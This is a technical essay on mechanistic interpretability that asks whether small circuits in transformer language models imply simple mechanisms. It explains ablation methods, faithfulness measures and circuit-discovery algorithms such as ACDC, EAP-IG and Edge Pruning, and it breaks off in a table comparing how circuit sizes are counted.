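# Does a smaller neural circuit mean a simpler mechanism? Structural sparsity and functional interpretability

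## What a circuit is, and why a small one is taken to be simple

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain which parts of a trained neural network produce a given output, and by what steps. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs come out right, but it leaves no description of those steps. A whole language model is far too large to explain at once, so researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour, such as choosing the right pronoun, and look for the part of the network that produces it, which they call a circuit. Some circuits have a dozen parts and some have thousands, and many researchers treat the smaller ones as better understood, or at least as easier to understand. They are inferring that a circuit with few parts has a simple mechanism, and this inference involves more steps than it first appears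 to.

### The model as a graph

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. Two kinds of component make these additions. An attention head moves information between positions. It weights each earlier token by its relevance to the current one, then adds transformed information from those tokens to the current position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately through a layer of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

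The residual stream is the sum of the original vector and everything the components have added to it, and it does no processing of its own. Any component can therefore feed any later one directly, however many layers lie between them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each such connection by a set of "virtual weights", the product of the earlier component's output weights and the later component's input weights.

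This is why researchers can draw the model as a graph. Heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, and an edge runs from each node to every node downstream of it. The edges add up fast. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put its edges at 32,491. (The figure is that high because each head has three separate inputs: the query and the key, which settle where the head looks, and the value, which settles what it carries.)

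The researcher chooses how fine to make the graph. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses the finest grain available. Each node is a single neuron or channel (one coordinate of a vector), and each edge is one nonzero weight.

A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces one chosen behaviour when the rest of the graph is switched off. Its size is the number of nodes or edges in it, or their share of the total. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order of work. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, choose how finely to divide the model into nodes, and remove the parts the behaviour doesn't need. They form hypotheses about what each remaining node does only after these steps, so they know the circuit's size before they understand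 how it works.

### Switching parts off

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) uses a task in which the model has to continue prompts of the form "when [name] [does something]" with "he" or "she". The names are common ones, such as Leo and Rita. To do this, the model has to move information about the name's gender from an early position to the last one. A small circuit might have a node that responds to female names, an attention head that carries this signal to the end of the prompt, and a few weights there that raise the score of "she" and lower that of "he".

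To test whether the head matters, researchers ablate it, which means they overwrite its output as the model runs and check how the two scores change. The result depends on what they replace the output with.

Zero ablation replaces a node's output with zeros. It is the simplest option and the crudest, because zero is not a neutral value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that later nodes may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Removing that offset can make the prediction worse even if the head carries no information about gender.

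Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. If the set has as many Leos as Ritas, the average still shows that a name occurred, but not which name. The mean erases whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant, so what is erased depends on the set. Wang and colleagues average over sentences built on the same template, with unrelated names filled in, to preserve information about the grammar. Gao and colleagues average over the model's whole training distribution, which erases much more.

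Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different prompt. The experimenter runs the model on the Leo sentence, stores the head's output, and inserts it into the run on the Rita sentence. If the head carries gender, the answer should shift from "she" towards "he". Conmy and colleagues prefer this method because, they argue, zeros and means push the network into states it would never reach by itself. However, the method misses nodes that carry only information the two prompts share. A node that signals that a pronoun of either gender is due, for example, gives the same output in both runs, so the swap has no effect.

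All three substitutions also work on a single edge, in which case only the node at the far end receives the altered value instead of the real one.

Ablation provides two tests of a circuit. The circuit is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and necessary if ablating it alone destroys the behaviour. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. In the pronoun example, the attention head may well be necessary, but it is not sufficient because it needs the node that detects the name. Conversely, Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name to the output only after the heads that normally do so are ablated. In a network with backups like these, a circuit can contain everything the intact model uses and still fail the test of necessity.

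Faithfulness is a matter of degree: how far the circuit reproduces what the full model does, by a stated measure. The version in Hanna and colleagues shows the mechanics. Give each edge a mark *i*, equal to 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. The input to a node is then the sum, over all its incoming edges, of

*i* · *z* + (1 − *i*) · *z*′

where *z* is the sending node's output in the current run and *z*′ is its output on the contrasting prompt. With every mark at 1, this is the ordinary model reading about Rita. With every mark at 0, it is the ordinary model reading about Leo. Let *b* and *b*′ be the score of "she" minus the score of "he" in those two cases, and *m* the same difference when only the circuit's edges carry the Rita values. Faithfulness is (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′). If the full model gives +4 for Rita and −4 for Leo, a circuit that gives +3 scores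 7/8, or about 0.88. Nothing in the formula looks at the steps in between.

### Why dense models are hard to read

A list of the nodes that matter would explain most of a mechanism if each node had one function, but most nodes in dense models (those trained in the ordinary way, with almost all weights nonzero) do not. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of vision neurons that fire for both poetry and dice. It also notes that when GPT-4 was used to describe all of the roughly 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model, a short description captured more than half of a neuron's variation in only 5,203 cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with attention heads and concludes that networks do not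 divide naturally into their architectural components.

The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. A layer with a hundred neurons has only a hundred mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network stores each feature (a property of the input that it represents) along one of these nearly perpendicular directions, it can hold more features than it has neurons, though the features interfere somewhat with one another. When each feature is rare, there is little interference because two features that share neurons seldom occur together. The simplest demonstration packs five features into two dimensions. On this view, a dense model is a noisy imitation of a much larger network in which each unit represents one feature and has few connections. This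 suggests training something like the larger, sparser network in the first place. Elhage and colleagues listed building models without superposition as one of three possible solutions, and expected it to reduce performance a lot.

Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, but superposition is a hypothesis about their cause. A neuron can also be polysemantic because the model's features, even if there are few of them, don't align with individual neurons. Neurons can still be useful for analyzing dense models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe the computations of ordinary language models as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, which are add-on networks that researchers train to untangle activations. Another argument for sparse weights is that a single weight in a dense model can take part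 in many circuits and contribute differently to each (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026).

### Three things called sparse

A model's weights are sparse when most of them are exactly zero, whatever the input. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. (Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their blocks on each token, often go by the name "sparse" as well, but nearly all their weights are nonzero.)

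A model's activations are sparse when few of its units are active on any one input, and the active units vary from input to input. Activations in the models of Gao and colleagues are also sparse, but much more mildly, with one in four nonzero.

A circuit is sparse when it contains a small share of the nodes or edges of the model it came from, whether or not most of the model's weights are zero. Hanna and colleagues, for example, look for circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the edges of GPT-2 small, a dense model. A model with very few nonzero weights could still need a large fraction of them for some behaviour.

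### From a low count to a simple mechanism

Most papers treat small circuits as simple without arguing for it. Hanna and colleagues say only that circuits with more edges should be more faithful but "less localized and interpretable". This assumption became prominent with the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, whose main measure of interpretability is the number of edges in a circuit, averaged over tasks. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the work, includes a chart that uses pruned circuit size as its interpretability axis.

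Gao and colleagues reason that interpretable models should be easy to untangle, so individual behaviours in them should have "compact standalone circuits". That is plausible, but using circuit size to measure interpretability requires the converse, that compact circuits are interpretable, which does not follow. They acknowledge this gap, calling circuit size "only a proxy", and they spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits to see what was in them.

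Inferring a simple mechanism from a low count requires the first four premises below. The fifth applies only to comparisons between a sparse model and a dense one.

1. The count is comparable between circuits. Twenty edges are fewer than two hundred only if an edge is the same kind of thing in both cases. Between two attention heads of GPT-2 small, an edge stands for a product of weight matrices with about 49,000 entries each; in the finest graphs it stands for one weight. Fidelity matters as well, since a search can usually shrink a circuit by settling for a worse match to the model. A fair comparison between models therefore needs matched fidelity: trim each circuit until it reproduces its own model equally well, and only then count. The ablation has to be the same too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the task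 a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation behind the test. The premise is false wherever units, fidelity or ablation differ enough to change which circuit comes out smaller.

2. The subgraph is what the model computes. This is a stronger form of what Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, call the circuit hypothesis, the idea that language models implement their capabilities in small subnetworks. Agreement in output is weak evidence for it. Two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps. A discussion in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses that comparison and adds that forcing the two to match in memory after every step would probably make them the same algorithm. The premise is false if nodes take on a different role once everything around them is ablated, or if the circuit gets its answers by a route that the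 intact model does not use. One symptom would be a circuit that agrees with its model on the prompts used in the search and departs from it on others.

3. The model, and not the search, determines the subgraph. Papers speak of "the" circuit for a task. As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, observe, this assumes that each pairing of a model and a task has a single stable circuit to discover. Suppose instead that one repeats the search from another random start, or with other prompts for the same task, and gets a different subgraph that passes the same tests. Then the premise is false, and the size of either subgraph reflects the search as well as the model.

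4. Fewer parts means less to understand. Sharkey and colleagues offer a usable standard of understanding: the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Functional interpretability, in that spirit, is how far a person can state what each part does and use the account to predict behaviour on new inputs. Ten nodes that each respond to several unrelated things may be harder to account for than a hundred with one job apiece, and in a coarse graph a single node can hide thousands of neurons. The premise is false if circuits of equal size differ widely in how well people can predict from them, or if the larger of two circuits is sometimes the easier to explain.

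5. A lower count in the sparse model shows that its computation is concentrated, meaning that fewer parts do the work. Other changes can lower the count as well. In thinning, the same parts do the work over fewer connections, so the number of edges falls while the number of nodes stays where it was. In redistribution, parts that had no share in the work before now take one, and a smaller circuit may then sit somewhere else in the network. The premise is false if either of these accounts for the drop. There is also a plain arithmetical worry about edges: in a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand, almost any set of nodes has far fewer edges among its members than the same number of nodes in a dense model, whether or not the model solves the task in a simpler way.

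## How pruning methods extract a circuit

Each of the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small can be in a circuit or out of it, so there are 2^32,491 possible subgraphs, too many for any search to try them all. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal task as finding, among all subgraphs that leave out at least a chosen share of the edges, the one whose predictions stay closest to the full model's. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the circuit and the model give every next token the same probability, and grows as the circuit assigns less probability to tokens that the model rates as likely. The methods below all find approximate solutions to some version of this problem, and they can find different circuits.

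### Greedy search

Researchers first found circuits by hand, one ablation at a time. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates this process. It needs a set of prompts, a matching set of contrasting prompts and a threshold τ. It starts with the whole graph and works back from the output node towards the input, testing each node's incoming edges one at a time. For each edge, it applies resample ablation and computes the KL divergence from the full model. If the divergence rises by less than τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge; otherwise, it restores the edge. The edges that remain after the last node form the circuit.

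Accounts of ACDC differ on what τ limits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, describes τ as a tolerance around the full model's value, which would cap the total damage. The original algorithm instead compares two successive subgraphs and removes an edge when *D*(new) − *D*(current) < τ, where *D* is the divergence from the full model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes the same rule. This rule limits the increase from each removal but not the total, so a thousand removals that each add slightly less than τ can add up to almost 1,000τ. Two ACDC circuits found with the same τ may therefore match their models to very different degrees.

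On the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges for this task, all of which earlier manual work had already found. ACDC is less dependable elsewhere. The order in which it visits a node's incoming edges is arbitrary, yet it changed the result in one experiment. ACDC also tends to miss parts that work against the behaviour. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, and ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds.

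ACDC is also slow, because it runs the model again for every edge. Bhaskar and colleagues timed it at over five hours for 200 IOI prompts on one H100 GPU, and over eleven hours for 400. And it starts from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) addresses this by training an agent with reinforcement learning to remove edges. A single frozen policy found faithful circuits for twelve training behaviours and transferred to new ones without further search.

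### Gradient scores

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces thousands of ablations with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from node *u* to node *v* as

(*z*′ − *z*) · ∇*L*

where *z* is the output of *u* on the prompt, *z*′ is its output on the contrasting prompt, and ∇*L* is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of *v*. (The loss can be any measure of the behaviour, such as the score of "he" minus the score of "she".) The first factor is the change that ablation would make to the edge's value, and the second is how steeply the loss responds to small changes there. Their product is a straight-line guess at the damage. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges at once, after which the researcher sorts them by absolute value and keeps the top *k*.

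Edge attribution patching (EAP) often estimates the effects of ablation poorly. Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and the effects of real ablation (*R*² = 0.27) in a small model completing Python documentation. EAP still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

One weakness is that the slope can be zero where the edge matters. With KL divergence as the loss this happens everywhere: the unablated model has zero divergence from itself, which is the minimum, so every slope there is zero and EAP cannot use that loss at all. Hanna and colleagues fix this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on *m* blends of the two prompts' embeddings, moving in equal steps from the contrasting prompt to the real one, and puts the average slope into the formula:

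(*z*′ − *z*) · (1/*m*) Σ ∇*L*(blend *k*), for *k* = 1 to *m*

With five integration steps, EAP-IG is about five times as slow as EAP but still far faster than ACDC. Across all edges, its ranking agrees less well than EAP's with the ranking from real ablation. EAP-IG does better among the top fifty or so edges, which matter most to a small circuit.

### One small graph, worked by hand

Take a toy network for the pronoun task, with an input node N, three heads A, B and C, and an output node O. It has six edges: one from N to each head, and one from each head to O. N is 1 for Rita and 0 for Leo, and each head copies the value it receives. A and B back each other up. O adds their two signals, caps the sum at 1 and multiplies it by 4, then adds the signal from C. The score for "she" is

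4 · min(1, A + B) + C

which comes to 5 for Rita and 0 for Leo. To keep the arithmetic short, let the damage be 5 minus the circuit's score, in place of the KL divergence, and let τ be 1.5. Greedy search runs as follows.

1. Remove A→O. B alone still reaches the cap, so the score stays at 5. The damage rises by 0 and the edge stays out.
2. Remove B→O. The score falls to 1, the damage rises by 4, and the edge goes back in.
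3. Remove C→O. The score falls to 4, the damage rises by 1, and the edge stays out.
4. N→A and N→C now lead nowhere, so both go. Removing N→B would add 4 to the damage, so it stays.

The circuit is N→B→O, with a score of 4 out of 5. If the search had visited B before A, it would have kept N→A→O.

On the Rita prompt, A + B is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either head doesn't affect the score. EAP therefore gives 0 to all four edges through A and B, and 1 each to N→C and C→O. With the same budget of two edges, the ranking keeps N→C→O, which scores 1 out of 5 and shares no edge with the greedy circuit. Exact ablation of each edge would give the same ranking, since removing either A→O or B→O alone doesn't change the score. The ranking fails because it tests each edge while its backup is still running, not because EAP is an approximation.

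EAP-IG does better. In the first two of its five blends (0.2 and 0.4), A + B is below the cap and the slope is 4. In the other three, the slope is 0. The average is 1.6, so the edges through A and B now rank above those through C. But these four edges tie for two places, and four of the six possible pairs score 0 because they contain no complete path from N to O (A→O with B→O, for example).

The highest-ranked edges don't necessarily form a connected graph. A node with no selected incoming edges receives only values from the contrasting prompt, and a node with no outgoing edges affects nothing, so Hanna and colleagues delete both kinds before counting. On a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, this clean-up removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges, and reduced its 1,000-edge circuit to 807. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the input embeddings to the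 first MLP block, on which much else depends.

One method grows the circuit backwards from the output, always adding the highest-scoring edge that feeds a node already included. This ensures that every included node leads to the output, but some may still have no input. Finding the best fully connected subgraph is suspected to be computationally intractable (NP-hard).

### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, trains switches for all edges together rather than judging each edge separately, while the model's own weights stay frozen. An ordinary transformer has no place for these switches because the residual stream mixes the outputs of earlier nodes before any later node reads them. Edge Pruning therefore stores those outputs separately in a list and builds each node's input from that list. This allows a separate switch for each connection between a node and an earlier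 node, but it uses more memory.

The input to a node is the sum already given for faithfulness, *i* · *z* + (1 − *i*) · *z*′ over all incoming edges, except that the mark *i* can take any value between 0 and 1. When *i* is 0.3, the edge carries 30 percent of its real value and 70 percent of its value on the contrasting prompt. This makes the output a smooth function of the marks, so gradient descent can adjust them.

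Without further constraint, many marks would settle at values like 0.3, which leave it unclear whether the edge belongs in the circuit. The method pushes marks toward 0 or 1 by drawing each one at random from a "hard concrete" distribution. It takes a random number, passes it through an S-shaped curve whose position depends on one learnable parameter per edge, stretches the result to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. This clipping puts a lot of the probability at exactly 0 and exactly 1.

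Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty on sparsity,

λ₁(*t* − *s*) + λ₂(*t* − *s*)²

where *s* is the current share of edges removed and *t* is the target. The two λ's are learned too, but by gradient ascent, so the pressure grows for as long as the circuit is too large. The target rises steadily from zero during training. (Runs tend to end slightly short of it, so the paper advises setting the final target above 1, a sparsity that no circuit could reach.) With edge switches alone, training got stuck at low sparsity. The published version adds a switch for each node, which can cut all of the node's outgoing edges together. At the end, a threshold such as 0.5 rounds every mark to 0 or 1, and the edges marked 1 are the circuit.

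On GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning was about as faithful as ACDC and EAP on two easy tasks and clearly more faithful on the other two, Greater-Than and a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. On that version of IOI, an Edge Pruning circuit with 1.2 percent of the edges matched the model as well as an ACDC circuit with 3.2 percent, or 2.65 times as many edges. Both circuits came from the same model, so the search method alone can more than halve a circuit's size. The next table compares the methods on IOI with 96.6 percent of edges removed, on one GPU.

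| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

None of this shows whether the edges are the right ones. To test that, Bhaskar and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles a short program into a working transformer, so the true circuit is known in advance. Edge Pruning recovered the circuit exactly for two programs, one that reverses a list and one that reports what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". This was an easy test, since the compiled models have two or three layers and ACDC had also recovered both circuits in full when it used zero ablation.

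The largest test was on CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters and 3,872,820 edges at this level of detail. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Edge Pruning found one circuit for prompts that give an instruction and another for prompts that give three solved examples.

| | Edges kept | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy | Same answer as the model |
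|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 (0.03%) | 79.25% | 82.00% | 90.00% |
| Solved examples | 1,464 (0.04%) | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

Each circuit is nearly as accurate as the model but gives a different answer from the model on about one expression in ten (last column), a noticeable gap for a question with only two possible answers. The two circuits share 653 edges, and those edges alone reach 72.5 percent accuracy on the instruction prompts, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt in largely the same way. Pruning at this scale took 32 H100 GPUs.

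### Masking weights as well, and saving time

An edge between two attention heads contains many individual weights. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, which jointly learns a mask for each weight and each edge. Its loss has three terms. The faithfulness term rewards the circuit for giving the full model's top answer. The completeness term rewards the network for doing no better than chance once the circuit is removed. The sparsity term penalises the share of weights and edges kept. None of these terms requires a connected graph, so a final step deletes anything that has no path to the input or the output.

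Their results on IOI depended on which parts were masked. Masking weights alone left 1.87 percent of the weights but 93.6 percent of the nodes and every edge between components, so the graph of heads and MLP blocks was almost as large as before. Masking both left 1.79 percent of the weights, 17.3 percent of the nodes and 2.03 percent of the edges, with 100 percent accuracy.

An ACDC circuit of similar size got only 51.6 percent, about what guessing between the two names would give. But Yu and colleagues tested it with zero ablation, while ACDC had found it using values from contrasting prompts, so the test did not match the search. They defend the stricter test by arguing that contrasting prompts remove too little. On IOI, the values an edge carries on the two prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction), so a "removed" edge still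 delivers nearly everything. A defender of ACDC can answer that the small remaining difference is exactly what is being studied. The disagreement is over whether a circuit should contain only the parts that distinguish Juana from Kristi or also the parts needed to produce a name at all.

Later work has used both versions of DiscoGP. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the edge masks alone, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies the joint masks to speech.

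Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) try to speed up mask learning in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They use EAP to discard only the lowest-scoring edges, then run Edge Pruning on the rest. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this took 1,579 seconds, 46 percent less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. The resulting circuit diverged from the full model by practically the same amount (0.188 against 0.190) and agreed slightly less with the hand-found circuit (0.759 against 0.772). The hybrid also kept a group of heads that stop the model from repeating the subject's name. EAP alone drops some of these heads at high sparsity because they work together and each scores low by itself. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that one task on one small model is thin evidence for a general method.

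### Learned node masks

For their weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues put the masks on the nodes (single neurons and channels), an approach that dates back to Subnetwork Probing, a 2021 method. Each node has one learnable number, which a step function converts to on or off in the forward pass. If the number is above zero, the node runs normally, and if it is below zero, the algorithm mean-ablates the node. Nodes are therefore always fully on or fully off, whereas Edge Pruning also trains with partially active edges, which it must round to on or off at the end.

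A step function is flat on both sides of the jump, so its slope there is zero and gradient descent can't adjust the node's number. In the backward pass, the algorithm instead uses the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. A node whose number is −0.1 is off, but the slope of a plain sigmoid there is about 0.25. If switching the node on would reduce the loss, its number rises and soon crosses zero. At −6 the slope is about 0.002, so the node will probably stay off.

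The loss is the task error plus a penalty on the circuit's size, and the search looks for the smallest circuit that reaches a target task error, normally 0.15. The resulting circuit still contains a few nodes that make almost no difference, which Gao and colleagues removed by hand before interpreting it.

### Which method is best

The most widely used comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It takes circuits of ten sizes from each method, from 0.1 percent of the edges up to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. The CPR score is the area under that curve, and higher is better. The CMD score is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, and zero is best, so a circuit that outperforms the full model improves CPR but worsens CMD.

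EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. Exact ablation of each edge, which EAP-IG approximates, did much worse on the same task in another small model, Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.49 against 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The exact method is slow, so they ran it on fewer prompts, and effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once, as in the toy graph above.

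A method's performance on very small circuits barely affects these scores. Both are areas computed across the share of edges kept, so circuits with less than 1 percent of the edges take up a hundredth of the axis. A method could fail completely at that size, which is the most useful to a human reader, and its CMD would rise by only about 0.01.

EAP-IG's lead has since narrowed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition built on the benchmark. The strongest entry on CPR averaged three EAP variants with an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. It reached 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, against 1.85 for EAP-IG, but covered only three of the model–task pairs. Another entry kept the EAP-IG scores but removed edges whose scores changed sign between data samples. It matched or slightly beat EAP-IG on CMD in most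 of the pairs it covered.

In 2026, EAP-IG is still the recommended default in *CircuitKIT*, but newer methods score groups of components together. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tests one of these, JuntaLearner, on twelve model–task pairs. It compares methods partly by circuit–model distance (CMD), which measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve pairs was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, a rival method. MAttr scored higher on the circuit performance ratio (CPR), mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's task performance, which CPR rewards and CMD penalizes.

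Other rankings differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that methods that optimise all edges jointly tend to perform best, and names DiscoGP as the state of the art, but it tests with zero ablation and measures accuracy. Rankings can also reverse between tasks. The method in *IBCircuit* (2026) was better than ACDC at recovering the nodes found by hand for IOI, but worse on Greater-Than.

### What the objectives reward

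| Method | Removes | Puts in their place | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | edges | values from a contrasting prompt | a small rise in divergence at each removal |
| EAP, EAP-IG | edges | the same, by estimate | a large predicted effect of each edge alone |
| Edge Pruning | edges | values from a contrasting prompt | low divergence at a target sparsity |
| DiscoGP | weights and edges | zero | the model's top answer, chance performance without the circuit, few parts |
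| Node masks | neurons and channels | average values | correct answers, few parts |

The last row differs from the others because Gao and colleagues choose node masks that minimise error on the task, without comparing the circuit's answers with the full model's. Where the model is wrong, the search favours a circuit that is right. It also favours removing parts that work against the correct answer, like the heads in IOI that lower the right name's score, because they increase both error and circuit size, even though the model uses them. Minimising KL divergence from the full model's output at least favours keeping them. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score to keep such parts, and accept that their circuits perform slightly worse as a result.

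None of the objectives in the table measures whether a person can understand the resulting circuit. A penalty on nodes counts a polysemantic neuron the same as a neuron with one job. If one polysemantic neuron can replace three neurons with one job each, the penalty favours it, and the circuit becomes smaller but harder to explain. When two circuits have equal loss and size, the random start or the order in which the method visits components determines which one it returns, even if the other is easier to understand. Syed and colleagues concede that their metrics "do not precisely capture meaningful human understanding". Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation. They tried to interpret their CodeLlama circuits by hand after removing more than 99.9 percent of the edges, but they isolated only one small region, found some curious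 behaviour in it, and left the rest for future work.

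## What is counted when a circuit is called small

Ranking circuits by size makes sense only if their sizes are counted in the same units, and studies in this literature often use different ones. The CodeLlama circuit for Boolean expressions has 1,041 edges between whole attention heads and MLP blocks. In a study that defines an edge as a single weight, a circuit with 1,041 edges would contain only 1,041 weights.

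### One model, several graphs

With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, GPT-2 small is a graph of 156 nodes and 32,491 edges. Gao and colleagues use much finer graphs, in which each edge is a single weight and the nodes include neurons, attention channels, and the individual points where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. In this scheme, the simplest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, has 3 nodes and 2 edges.

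Under the same scheme, each MLP block of GPT-2 small would become 4,608 nodes (768 reads, 3,072 neurons and 768 writes) and about 4.7 million edges. In the coarse graph, the same computation is a single node.

Studies also differ in how they count nodes across token positions. Gao and colleagues remove a node at every position or at none, so a neuron counts once however many positions it works at. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions as two nodes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) divides edges by the singular vectors they use, which are separate directions along which one component can pass information to another. An edge that uses three of these directions counts as one edge but three edge–vector pairs.

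The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five language models on six tasks, using different units. One of the models, Gemma-2-2B, has 234 units when they are attention heads and MLP blocks, 239,616 when they are MLP neurons, and 425,984 when they are sparse-autoencoder features. For each prompt, they kept the top-scoring 10 percent of units, which in Gemma-2-2B is 23 heads and MLP blocks or about 24,000 neurons. They defined a task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of its prompts.

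With components as nodes, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6 percent of each prompt's own circuit. With neurons, it covered 3.9 percent. But the neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks did, while for component circuits the difference was 0.7 points. Indirect object identification was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. So the same models appear to reuse one set of parts for every task when the nodes are components, and to have separate parts for each task when the nodes are neurons. The neuron circuits are also a much smaller share of the model, partly because the voting rule discards every neuron that varies too much between prompts. Their small size therefore doesn't show that the model needs few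 neurons to answer any one prompt.

### The architecture sets the total

Even with a single definition of nodes and edges, the number of edges depends more on a model's layout than on its size. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. Pythia-410m has 24 layers with 16 heads each, which gives 80,581 edges. Pythia-1b has more than twice as many parameters but only 10,009 edges, because it has 16 layers with 8 heads each. Each component can feed every later one, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, which is 408 in Pythia-410m and 144 in Pythia-1b.

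Their circuits for a copying task kept 4.3 percent of the edges of Pythia-410m and 9.4 percent of the edges of Pythia-1b. The Pythia-410m circuit is less than half the size of the other by percentage but more than three times as large by count, with about 3,465 edges against 941. Neither ranking is a fair test of which mechanism is simpler, because the circuits don't match their models equally well. The KL divergence was 0.29 for Pythia-410m and 0.48 for Pythia-1b, so the circuit with fewer edges was also less faithful.

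The number of edges also depends on how a head's inputs are counted. Pythia-160m has 12 layers of 12 heads, the same as GPT-2 small, but Bayat Makou and colleagues give it 11,467 edges, about a third of the 32,491 in GPT-2 small. Nearly all of the difference arises because the query, key and value inputs are counted separately for GPT-2 small but as a single input for Pythia-160m. With one input per head, GPT-2 small would have 11,611 edges. That is still 144 more than Pythia-160m, because each head in GPT-2 small can feed the MLP block in its own layer, whereas in Pythia the heads and the MLP block of a layer run in parallel.

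### Fewer edges among the same nodes

A circuit can also have fewer edges in a sparse model than in a dense one simply because the sparse model has fewer weights. Suppose a layer connects 100 inputs to 100 outputs through 10,000 weights, and a circuit joins 20 of the inputs to 20 of the outputs. The circuit has 400 edges, or 4 percent of the layer's weights. Removing 70 percent of the weights at random leaves about 3,000, of which about 120 belong to the circuit. The circuit has lost most of its edges, but it has the same 40 nodes and still accounts for about 4 percent of the layer's weights.

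The table adds two other ways in which pruning to 3,000 weights could turn out.

| | Nodes in circuit | Edges in circuit | Share of original weights | Share of surviving weights |
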